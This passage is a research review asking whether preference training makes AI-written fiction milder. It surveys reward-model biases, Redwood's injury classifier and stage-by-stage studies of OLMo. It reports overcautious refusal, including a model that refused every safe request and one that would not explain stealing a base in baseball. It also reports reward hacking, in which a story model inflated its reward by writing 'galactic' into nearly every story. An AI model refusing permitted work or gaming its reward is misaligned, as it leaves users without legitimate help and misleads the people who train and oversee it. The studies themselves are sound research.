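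The researchers use sentiment as their example. They had GPT-4o turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and also rewrote chat replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in both directions. When they rewrote the chat replies back to their original sentiment, the scores did not return to their original values, so the side effects of rewriting were large enough to matter. These pairs are the closest in any of these studies to matched dark and mild texts, but an angry film review is not dark fiction. Changing the tone can also easily spoil the sense. In one review, the writer had kindly given a film 2 instead of 1, and the rewritten version called it "without a doubt the best movie".

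*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this method to five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, and vagueness. For each feature, it used 100 questions and collected three human judgements on every pair. It tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset and three commercial models acting as judges.

The reward models scored the answer formatted as a list higher 89.5% of the time, close to the rate at which people chose it. They scored the wordier answer higher 60.1% of the time. Their rankings differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to score it higher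 (+0.36).

The imbalance in the training data was sometimes small. In a sample of that data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. If such a slight imbalance can produce a strong preference, a reward model could penalise dark text heavily even if raters didn't reject it very often. But other features that accompany jargon may have contributed to the preference, and the study didn't isolate the imbalance as the cause.

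A bias towards vagueness could affect dark fiction even if a reward model doesn't penalise darkness. A torture scene is disturbing largely because of its details, such as the strap, the humming, and what the man reaches for next. If a reward model scores broad statements above specific ones, it might favour a scene that mentions "unspeakable cruelty" without describing it. However, the questions used to test vagueness were about research on language processing, and a reward model may treat description in a story differently.

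The researchers also reduced some of these preferences by training the reward models further on pairs in which GPT-4o had added an unwanted feature to the answer that raters had already rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in their RewardBench scores. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did.

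In effect, the extra pairs taught the models to score a feature lower by putting it in the rejected answer. Models could learn to score lurid writing lower in the same way if it appears in rejected replies.

The rewriting method may mismeasure the penalty for dark scenes because it assumes that a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions. That is plausible for typing errors but doubtful for cruelty, because the model doing the rewriting is itself an assistant. It might write a torturer's remorse fluently, then only partly restore the original enjoyment. The two versions would then be too alike, and the measured penalty would be too small. If it restored the cruelty in full but wrote it badly, the reward model might give the scene a lower score for the bad writing, making the penalty look too large. Human writers could produce both versions instead, but that would cost more.

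## Controlled experiments: changing the labels or the reward

To find out which labels gave a reward model its preferences, researchers have to change the labels or the reward, retrain and compare the results, because scoring existing models cannot show this. Such experiments show that a few hundred slanted comparison pairs can give a reward model a strong preference. They also suggest that a model trained on a reward learned from readers' votes can start writing stories in which villains are redeemed, although nobody had judged harm. But only one of the experiments measured anything close to darkness, by counting injuries.

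### A few hundred pairs about lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much slanted data it takes to make a reward model favour lists. They removed every example containing a list from a public dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer contained a list and the rejected one was the same answer without the list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in the list.

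| List pairs added, as a share of the data | Test pairs in which the list scored higher |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the lists, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.7% about 500. The first 100 pairs produced most of the effect on lists. At 0.7%, the reward model favoured lists about as often as GPT-4 Turbo, which chose them 76% of the time in the same test. Bold text needed more data, as 0.14% raised the preference for it only from 57.5% to 61%, but 0.7% raised it to 88%.

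Public harmlessness data contains few stories, but this experiment suggests that a few might be enough to teach an aversion to dark fiction. The conditions favoured a large effect, though. Each added pair differed in only one respect, all the labels agreed, and the researchers had removed any examples that might have taught the opposite. A list is also much easier to recognise than cruelty. Raters labelling torture scenes would sometimes disagree, and the scenes would also differ in length, style and plot.

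The percentages show how often the list scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that gave every list an extra hundredth of a point would score 100% on this test but change an assistant far less than one that gave every list an extra point. The size of the gap relative to β determines how far training moves the model.

Zhang and colleagues also used four of their reward models to train a chat model with DPO. The chat model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. All four trained models used lists and bold text more often than the original chat model. This included the one trained with the reward model that had no added pairs in its own training data, although that reward model had shown almost no preference for lists. It may have given higher scores to something that tends to accompany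 lists, such as thoroughness. Similarly, a reward model that scored stories about a cruel torturer and a remorseful one equally could still make a chat model's stories milder if it gave higher scores to tidy endings.

### Annotators, rules and refusals

Raters also apply preferences that nobody intended. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some of OpenAI's annotators, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The paper gives this as an example of annotators falling back on their own biases when their instructions are underspecified. A rater with no guidance on fiction could just as easily assume that a responsible torture scene must show that the torturer has a conscience.

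The researchers' alternative was to break the company's policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the reward became

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. The researchers chose the weights so that the total reward ranked sample responses as the policy required. They needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to tune the grading model's prompts.

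They then compared three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. Members of the team judged the responses without knowing which version had written them:

| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness labels and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

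F1 is a kind of average of the first two columns that drops sharply if either score is low. The rules' lead over helpfulness labels alone is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The version with human safety labels came last because it refused too often. In one published example, it wouldn't explain how to steal a base in baseball.

Both methods used explicit instructions, since the annotators who supplied the safety labels had detailed guidelines and months of experience. The methods differed in how the policy reached the model. Human labels had to pass through a reward model first, and Mu and colleagues found that this step could badly distort the policy.

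The researchers' first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. For safe requests, only a third of the data included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so examples in favour of refusing outnumbered examples against it by three to one. The model refused everything because the data contained too few cases in which refusing was wrong, not because the annotators had asked for that behaviour. The researchers corrected this by adding refusals as bad answers to safe requests. Harmlessness data with no grim story among the preferred responses would have a similar gap, which could affect the model's tone instead of its refusals.

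The study measured style only in refusals. It counted a refusal as ideal if it briefly apologised, said the model couldn't help, and had none of a list of faults, including judgemental language. In a smaller version of the model, helpfulness training alone produced no ideal refusals, human safety labels produced them 93.8% of the time, and the rules 76.7%. The study gives no separate figure for judgemental language. Such a figure would be weak evidence about moralising in fiction anyway, because the fault was criticism of the user, and a story can moralise without criticising the user, for example by making a torturer repent.

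The policy required the model to comply with the request "Write a story where the main character commits suicide", which amounts to a fiction exemption for self-harm. But the study reports no separate results for stories. Its main measure was whether the model refused, so a story in which the character decided against suicide would still have counted as compliance.

Another finding is that reinforcement learning on helpfulness labels made the model safer, although the helpfulness data contained no requests for unsafe content. In the smaller model, the share of responses without disallowed content rose from 71% to 85%, if the published table has two column headings swapped, as the surrounding text implies. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. If so, labels that have nothing to do with harm can teach a model to avoid unpleasant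 material, and that avoidance could carry over to stories.

### Counting injuries in fan fiction

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* discusses an experiment, published in 2022, in which people labelled fiction itself. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether a system could avoid a particular failure with extreme reliability. The failure it chose was a story continuation in which somebody gets injured. Redwood wanted something fairly easy to avoid, but the choice was otherwise arbitrary, and it had no particular interest in making fiction gentler.

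Contractors read continuations of fan fiction excerpts that were likely to turn violent. They judged whether somebody got injured or an existing injury got worse. The rule covered events and ignored tone, so a torturer could gloat while laying out his instruments without breaking it, but a hero twisting his ankle would break it. The rule had no exemption for fiction because all the text was fiction.

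Redwood used the labels to train a classifier to predict whether a person would see an injury in a continuation. A separate language model, tuned on fiction, wrote continuations, and the system discarded them until one passed the classifier's threshold. The project aimed for people to prefer the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one at least about half the time when they judged coherence, reasonableness and fit with the story.

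The filter reduced the rate of injuries, and the researchers concluded that they could set very conservative thresholds without significantly affecting quality. But the project did not reach its original aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In a later note on their announcement of the results, the researchers called its tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" (the note is included in BlueDot Impact's audio version of the post, *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*).

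The finding about quality doesn't show that dark fiction survived the filter. The judges compared how good the continuations were, not how dark they were, and a scene in which the blow never lands can be just as well written. Also, if most continuations contained no injury to begin with, the filter would rarely change anything, so average quality would stay about the same even if every fight scene got worse.

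An early version of Redwood's classifier sometimes missed injuries that were implied but not described. In one test, a man aimed his gun at someone and pulled the trigger, and the classifier accepted the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." It also accepted "I dropped my baby as I ran." Redwood originally planned to use the classifier, in a second step, as the reward for training a story writer. A writer trained on this early version might have learned to imply violence instead of leaving it out. Its stories would then be less graphic but could be just as disturbing, so only readers could tell whether the tone had changed.

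The experiment shows that people can label dark events in fiction well enough to train a useful classifier. But the filter left the writing model unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from such labels.

### Training story writers on other rewards

Two experiments from 2026 trained models to write stories using rewards with no explicit harmlessness component. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to write stories of about 1,000 words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and scored it out of 100. Its instructions were to value coherence and dislike clichés, but to have "no preferences with respect to the ideas or themes".

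Training directly on these scores raised them by 39 points. Further training made the model's output collapse towards a narrow range, so the researchers stopped the training by hand. Some narrowing was likely because they had used no KL penalty. The output lost variety even though the grader had been told to be neutral about themes, which fits general flattening better than an aversion to any particular subject.

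The instruction about themes may not have made the grader neutral, though. Claude Opus 4.1 had its own safety training, and the prompt also told it to dislike "over-wrought elements", which it might take to include extreme cruelty. Ye and Benton did not test a grader without the instruction, and they didn't measure how dark the stories were. A simple check would be to have the grader score the torture scene with and without the torturer's remorse, then see whether the gap between the scores changes when the instruction is removed.

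The other experiment used readers' preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on 12,414 story prompts. The reward came from a reward model trained on Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues had collected for LitBench. Baldo and colleagues expected reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without writing better stories.

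They tracked quality with a separate benchmark, in which another language model scored 96 stories on 22 criteria. With the readers' reward alone, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8, while the reward remained high. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

In a second run, a language model read a sample of the new stories every five training steps and described any bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. Another model then checked every story for these habits, and each one it found lowered the story's reward by half a point. This run peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5.

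Several of the habits closely resemble the remorseful torturer. In one, a villain or sceptic confronts the hero and adopts the hero's position within the same scene, often in tears after a short speech. In another, a character feels guilty about something harmful he did until someone explains that it secretly saved many lives. A third is a sentimental epilogue that goes on long after the story has ended.

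This is some of the best evidence that a story-writing model can learn to redeem its villains without harmlessness labels in the reward. Reddit users vote for stories they enjoy, yet training on those votes seems to have encouraged villains who convert and guilty characters who turn out to be heroes. If ordinary preference data reflect a similar taste, helpfulness labels alone could produce the scene in which the torturer thinks of his daughter.

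But Baldo and colleagues began with a released model that had already been through post-training, probably including safety training. It may already have tended to write about redemption, and the readers' reward may only have strengthened the habit. A language model identified the habits from stories that scored above average for their prompts, so some may be common to all the stories rather than encouraged by the reward. Other habits, such as raising every conflict to a cosmic scale, have little to do with mildness. The researchers did not measure how dark the stories were, and a better benchmark score might come from shorter epilogues rather than more convincing villains.

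### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on different harm labels and then compare the fiction they write. The test would need pairs of scenes that answer the same request and differ only in how dark they are. In one pair, a torturer would enjoy his work in one scene and regret it in the other. Other pairs could cover dread, bleak endings and petty cruelty. Human writers would write both versions, and independent readers would check that the two were equally well written.

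Raters would then choose the less harmful scene in each pair. Half the raters would get no guidance on fiction. The researchers would tell the other half that cruelty or despair in a story the user requested does not count as harm unless the text gives practical help with real harm. This second group could also call a pair a tie. The researchers would enter each tie into the data twice, once in each order, to teach the reward model to give the two scenes equal scores.

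These choices would test part of the hypothesis before any training. If raters without the exemption chose the milder scene only half the time, a model could not learn a general preference for mild fiction from their labels. If they chose it much more often than the other group did, training could begin.

The researchers would take one base model, give it a single round of SFT, and make four copies:

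| Copy | Preference labels |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness-only | Ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
| Standard | The same, plus ordinary harm comparisons with no stories |
| No-exemption | The same as the standard copy, plus the scenes labelled without the exemption |
| Exemption | The same as the standard copy, plus the scenes labelled with the exemption |

Extra helpfulness comparisons would keep the total amount of data equal. Judging by the list experiment, the number of scenes could be small, since 0.7% of a dataset the size of Anthropic's original 86,000 comparisons would be about 600 pairs. Each copy would need its own reward model but the same training settings. The training would be repeated at several values of β, because a weak KL penalty might produce an effect that a stronger one would prevent. The SFT examples should include good dark fiction, because otherwise the starting model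 might already write torturers so gentle that changing the labels could have little further effect.

Each copy would also need several training runs, because with only one run each, the copies could easily differ in tone for reasons unrelated to the labels. Ye and Benton saw significant differences between runs that used identical data but different random seeds. Mu and colleagues averaged their results over five late checkpoints because reinforcement learning results vary so much.

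The researchers would measure three outcomes separately. The first is how often each copy refuses or states limits, on requests ranging from mildly unpleasant to extremely dark. The second is tone, which readers would rate without knowing which copy wrote the scene. The researchers should compare tone only on requests that every copy answered. If one copy refused all the darkest requests, its remaining scenes would look milder because the requests were milder. The third is the intensity of joyful scenes, such as the one about the baker who loves his bread, which readers would also rate to find out whether all intensity had fallen.

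The last outcome to measure is the best dark scene each copy can write. Each copy would get the same large number of prompts and attempts, including some prompts that ask it to continue an opening by a human writer. Resampling an ordinary prompt would not be enough, since a model may be able to write a scene that it produces extremely rarely. If these attempts failed, the researchers could train the copy briefly on a few dark scenes. A quick recovery would suggest that the copy had never lost the ability.

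| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The copies with harm labels refuse more or state more limits, but the scenes they write are as dark as the helpfulness-only copy's | Something like an explicit rule |
| Refusals are equal, but the standard or no-exemption copy writes milder torturers than the helpfulness-only copy, with equally joyful bakers and good dark scenes under a strong prompt | An aversion learned from harmlessness labels |
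| All four copies write equally mild torturers, milder than the starting model's, but their bakers are as joyful as before | An aversion learned from helpfulness labels |
| Torturers and bakers lose about the same intensity in every copy | General flattening |
| A copy cannot write a convincing torturer under any prompt or after brief training, though the starting model could | Lost capacity |

The standard copy most closely resembles assistants trained on public harmlessness data, which contain few stories. If it wrote milder torturers than the helpfulness-only copy, the effect of labels about robbery and insults would have spread to fiction. If only the no-exemption copy wrote milder ones, raters' judgements of stories could cause an aversion, but existing assistants would have acquired one this way only if their developers' private data included enough such judgements. If the exemption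 copy wrote darker scenes than the standard copy, adding the exemption would be an easy remedy for developers.

A smaller version of the experiment could stop after training the four reward models and compare how they score new pairs of scenes. A large gap in the no-exemption reward model and none in the exemption model would show that the instructions had changed the reward. Equal scores would be less conclusive, since the chat model in the list experiment used more lists even when its reward model scored them only slightly higher.

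## Training stages: when the darkness leaves the text

Nobody is known to have run that experiment. An easier test is to take a model whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training, give every copy the same unfinished story, and see at which stage the continuations become milder. If anger and menace disappear during SFT, the model lost them before any preference training. If they disappear during DPO, preference training is a likelier cause. In OLMo, angry sentences mostly disappear during SFT when the model continues stories from *The New Yorker*, but mostly during DPO when it continues stories from a self-publishing website.

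### Four versions of one model

Li and colleagues used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The 28 Tell Me a Story writers worked from prompts in workshops. The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of OLMo 32B each wrote five continuations from every cut. The researchers compared these continuations with the author's own text from the same point on.

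The base model received only the unfinished story. The other three also received an instruction to finish it in "the same tone, style, and narrative voice", so a milder continuation went against the request.

A classifier then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. For the *New Yorker* stories, the average percentage of sentences in each family was:

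| Family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

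Conflict fell by 39 points in total, 36 of them during SFT. Surprise and curiosity fell by 19.5 points, 12.4 of them during DPO. RLVR changed little in any family.

### Less surprise, but as much gloom

These figures fit the hypothesis poorly. Before OLMo had trained on any preference pairs, its continuations contained only about half as much conflict as the human text. DPO removed about two more points.

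DPO didn't make the stories less unpleasant overall either. Conflict, fear and sadness together made up 28.2% of sentences after SFT and 29.6% after DPO. Conflict fell slightly, but fear and sadness rose, and both ended above the human level. A model with a general aversion to dark material should have written less of all three.

DPO mainly reduced surprise and curiosity, which fell by nearly half. Li and colleagues singled out surprise, curiosity and conflict because theories of narrative treat them as the sources of tension in a story. A torture scene without surprise or curiosity could still have a frightened prisoner, but the reader would no longer wonder what the torturer was about to do. Typicality bias could explain this loss without any distaste for cruelty, since familiar plot turns seldom surprise readers.

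One published example is about a painter who wakes up after a painted room seemed to cross into ordinary life. The base model continues with "Something was terribly wrong." In the RLVR version's continuation, the painter gets up and feels "strangely refreshed". In the human author's version, he smells bacon frying. This is hardly more menacing, but the researchers note that it keeps the uncanny premise. The excerpts are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how often such a change occurs.

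### A doubtful starting point

The large fall at SFT depends on the base model's 46.7%, which is more than twice the human share and may be unreliable. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human text. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a longer sentence has more chances to include something angry. The researchers also sampled every version at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random and can make a base model ramble.

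The base model's continuations also became more emotional when it was given more of the story. Conflict and surprise together made up 71% of its sentences when the cut came at 40% of the story and 85% when it came at 90%. The combined share hardly changed in the human text, at 42% and 39.5%, so the base model was probably not just following the authors towards tense endings.

The change in prompt matters too. When Li and colleagues gave the base model the continuation instruction as plain text, the combined share for *New Yorker* stories fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. Surprise and curiosity rose, so conflict must have fallen by more than ten points without any further training. That is over a quarter of the drop the table shows at SFT. The test did not include the special formatting that chat models use, so it may not capture the full effect of the prompt.

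Comparing SFT with DPO is safer, because both versions received the same prompt and wrote continuations of similar length. Comparing each version with the human text instead of the base model is also useful. When the cut came at 40%, which left the longest continuations, the SFT version's combined share was 42.5%, almost exactly the human 42.0%, and DPO reduced it to 22.6%. Nearly all of the shortfall in combined tension for these continuations therefore appeared at the preference stage. When the cut came at 90%, the SFT version's share had already fallen to 29.2%, well below the human share.

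### The opposite pattern on StoryStar

The other two collections contain less conflict to begin with, and the base model stayed close to the human level:

| Percentage of sentences | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Me a Story: conflict | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Tell Me a Story: surprise and curiosity | 15.2 | 32.7 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Tell Me a Story: neutral | 36.2 | 28.8 | 36.6 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
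| StoryStar: conflict | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| StoryStar: surprise and curiosity | 13.3 | 23.7 | 17.1 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| StoryStar: neutral | 38.6 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 37.2 | 38.8 |

On StoryStar, conflict fell by 4.5 points, of which DPO accounts for 2.6 and SFT for 1.3. The collection has only 100 stories, but the 95% confidence intervals for the SFT and DPO versions do not overlap. On Tell Me a Story, SFT again accounts for most of the fall.

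These stories are also the study's best evidence for a selective loss of emotion rather than a general flattening. In both collections, the RLVR version's share of conflict was a little over half the human share, while surprise and curiosity ended within two points of the human level. On StoryStar, OLMo wrote about the same share of neutral sentences as the human writers, but far fewer angry or disgusted ones. A general loss of intensity should have reduced surprise and increased the share of neutral sentences.

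The two tables contradict each other less than they seem to. DPO had a fairly consistent effect, reducing the conflict that remained after SFT by 21% on *The New Yorker*, 22% on Tell Me a Story and 31% on StoryStar. The effect of SFT varied much more, from 13% on StoryStar to 77% on *The New Yorker*, where the base model's starting figure is the most doubtful.

### An angry sentence is not a cruel one

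All of this concerns emotion labels, and none of the families measures cruelty. A torturer who snarls at his prisoner adds to conflict, but if he hums as he works, the sentence may count as neutral. If he openly enjoys himself, the label might be joy, which belongs to the warmth family. A story about neighbours shouting at each other could therefore score higher on conflict than one about a calm or cheerful torturer.

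Remorse belongs to the sadness family, so the rise in sadness at the DPO stage on *The New Yorker* could reflect more repentant villains. But the family also includes grief and disappointment, and the published results for each stage give only family totals. Sentence labels also can't show how a story ends, since a continuation full of fear could finish with a rescue.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. The researchers adapted it from a model trained on Reddit comments, using 12,000 literary sentences labelled by GPT-5.5. It sorted 66% of new sentences into the correct group out of four (conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral, or anything else), and it found only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict. Li and colleagues show by simulation that errors of this size would shrink the gap between OLMo and the human authors rather than create it. That conclusion depends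 on the classifier making the same errors on both kinds of text. If OLMo's villains express their anger more quietly than human authors' villains, the classifier could miss more of it in OLMo's stories.

A better measure would have readers judge how cruel, frightening or bleak each continuation is, which the study did not do. The researchers say their results show where the change occurs, but not why.

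### Other models end near the human level

Li and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models. They reported conflict and surprise only as a combined share. For *New Yorker* stories, the percentages were:

| Model | Human | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0 | 79.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 68.4 | 35.3 |
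| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 | 55.1 | 32.8 |

The human figures differ because the researchers matched each model to the stories available for it. Post-training lowered the combined share in every model, but only OLMo ended far below the human share. On the other two collections, Qwen, Llama and Gemma all ended above it. Llama's final version had a combined share of 55.9% on Tell Me a Story, more than twice the human share of 25.4%.

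OLMo's large shortfall may therefore reflect its own training data more than post-training in general. The researchers considered whether post-training might remove excess emotion, as a good editor would, but rejected the idea partly because OLMo overshot the human level. That objection is weak for the other three models, at least on this measure. Those models could still have too little conflict and too much surprise, which a combined share would not show.

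Post-training affects emotional expression differently across models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured how much frustration models expressed in their own replies to puzzles and questions. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, although the three base models had been broadly similar. One pass of DPO over 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles then reduced frustrated behaviour across different kinds of task. Such training might also make a model's fictional characters less emotional, but a model's own complaints are not the same as a villain's anger. The two may not change together, since Gemma's fiction became less emotionally charged after post-training while its own replies became more frustrated.

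Preference training may mute emotion in other kinds of writing as well. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that DPO suppressed sentiment in summaries by 25–30% and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by 30–40%. The paper attributes this to a preference for conservative outputs. However, a summary can reasonably be calmer than its source, so muting emotion may improve summaries but harm horror stories.

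### The same plot after DPO

DPO also makes OLMo's stories more alike. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts and collected, for each prompt, two stories by people and two by each of ten models, including the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers left out the base version because it did not write coherent stories, which is another reason for caution about base models' fiction.

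In each comparison, a judge saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and chose the one whose narrative was closer to the reference. Judges considered themes, events and outcomes, but not style, names or setting. Human annotators judged 100 comparisons and agreed with each other 86% of the time. Automated methods, which agreed with the annotators about 80% of the time, judged the rest.

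When one of the two candidates came from the same source as the reference, the automated judge chose that candidate 30.8% of the time for human authors and between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the larger models. The SFT version of OLMo 7B had the lowest rate of any model, 62.6%. In a separate comparison of human authors and the three OLMo versions, stories from the DPO and final versions were very similar, both within each version and between the two.

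Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the similarity among the SFT version's outputs from 99.2% to 76.9%, but hardly affected the other two versions. A writer who dislikes the SFT version's first torture scene might get a different plot by raising the temperature, but this is much less likely to work after DPO.

Li and colleagues found a similar drop in stylistic variation. Each version of the 32B model wrote five continuations from the same cutoff point, and these varied 0.83 times as much as the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. Pacing also became more even, with fewer abrupt changes of subject between sentences, although that change began with SFT.

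These measures support general flattening at the preference stage, but they do not show whether the stories became milder. A model that gave every torturer the same triumphant ending would score as highly for similarity as one that made them all repent. The percentages also depend on the choice of models, because the judges compare each story with stories from the other sources in the pool. The three OLMo 7B versions are closely related, so a story by the DPO version may lose a comparison to a near-copy by the final version.

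### From timing to cause

OLMo's training stages do not divide cleanly into imitation (SFT) and preferences (DPO), and neither label is accurate.

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the SFT data for the 7B Instruct model include text written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had already trained those models on human preferences. If that training changed how they write villains, OLMo could have learned the change by imitating their text. The fall in conflict at SFT is therefore evidence against OLMo's own preference pairs as the main cause, but not against preference labels altogether.

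A drop in darkness at the DPO stage is hard to attribute to harmlessness ratings, because the preference pairs for OLMo's 7B Instruct model are not harmlessness labels. If the 32B model was trained on similar pairs, its lower conflict on StoryStar after DPO is evidence that preference training can make fiction less angry, but only indirect evidence about the effect of harm judgements.

The order of the stages also matters, because a later stage can only remove what an earlier one has left. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two versions of OLMo 7B, one trained to reason before answering (Think) and one to answer directly (Instruct). Averaged over 15 tasks, the Think model lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at SFT and 4% at DPO, while the Instruct model lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Yet they finished with similar shares of the original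 diversity, 38% and 34%.

SFT can even restore diversity that earlier training removed. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT version, which had already lost diversity. It recovered a median of 40% of that loss, probably because the Instruct examples were more varied.

The same study suggests that RLVR (reinforcement learning with checkable rewards) is not the main cause of flattening in stories. Some OLMo versions went straight from the base model to RLVR, without SFT or DPO, and stayed about as diverse as the base model on creative writing prompts. The fully trained Think and Instruct models lost 63% of that diversity, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RLVR-only versions won only about half of their comparisons, so their training avoided the flattening but did not improve their stories.

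Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested a preference about harm stage by stage, which gives a useful contrast. Nguyen gave models an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user requests, one harmless and one harmful. The message stops just before the result. A neutral model should give heads and tails equal probability. The score is the probability of the result that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other.

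In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, which belongs to the same line of models that Li and colleagues used for fiction, the score stayed near 0.10 from the base model through SFT. It jumped to about 0.40 at DPO, or roughly a 70% probability for the harmless task, and RLVR did not change it when the test used plain text. The preference for harmless tasks appeared at DPO, after most of the conflict had disappeared from the *New Yorker* continuations. A single aversion to everything harmful or unpleasant would not easily explain both changes.

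The coin-flip test has little to do with fiction, though. Most of its harmful tasks are requests for practical help, such as making nerve agents or using a stolen credit card, and only one, a script for a snuff film, resembles a request for a dark story. A model could avoid the practical requests and still write excellent fiction about a poisoner.

Nguyen also found that a model can change internally while its score stays flat. Predictions read from the base model's intermediate layers showed a preference for the harmless task that peaked at 0.31, but the last layers mostly cancelled it. SFT erased this hidden preference without visibly changing the output, and DPO then created a stronger one that reached the output. SFT might likewise change how a model represents cruelty in fiction, while its stories stay the same until DPO.

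The Think version of OLMo 32B went through the same training stages but never developed the preference for harmless tasks. Nguyen suggests that the difference comes from the content of the preference data, because Think's pairs compared reasoning while Instruct's compared chat responses. Researchers could check whether fiction follows the same pattern by having both models continue the StoryStar stories at each stage. If DPO reduced conflict in Instruct but not in Think, the cause would more likely be something in the chat preferences than DPO itself. Readers would still have to judge whether the stories had become less cruel or just contained less shouting.

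## Finished models: milder plots, weaker villains and moral commentary

Developers rarely release models from earlier stages of training, so most studies of AI fiction compare a finished assistant's stories with stories by people. These studies are evidence about the last step in the causal chain, whether the change is large enough to show in the text. The assistants write happier plots and more predictable endings, and they portray villains less faithfully than heroes. But these differences don't grow steadily as the material gets darker, and the largest study of villains suggests that models have more trouble portraying scheming than cruelty.

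### Fewer stories that end badly

In an early comparison, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues collected 819 synopses of recent, little-known films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each from its genre and a reworded title and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then classified 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

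| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall ("riches to rags") | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, final fall ("Oedipus") | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise ("rags to riches") | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed the "man in a hole" arc, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again. This was also the most common arc in the human synopses, so GPT-4 could have used it so often simply because it was common. That explains the steady rises and falls in the table less well. Falls were more than three times as common as rises in the films, but GPT-4 wrote ten rises for every fall.

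This looks like a tendency towards happy outcomes, though it could come from any stage of training. Typicality bias depends on which text the base model assigns high probability, and the study did not include GPT-4's base model. Tian and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as one possible explanation but did not test it.

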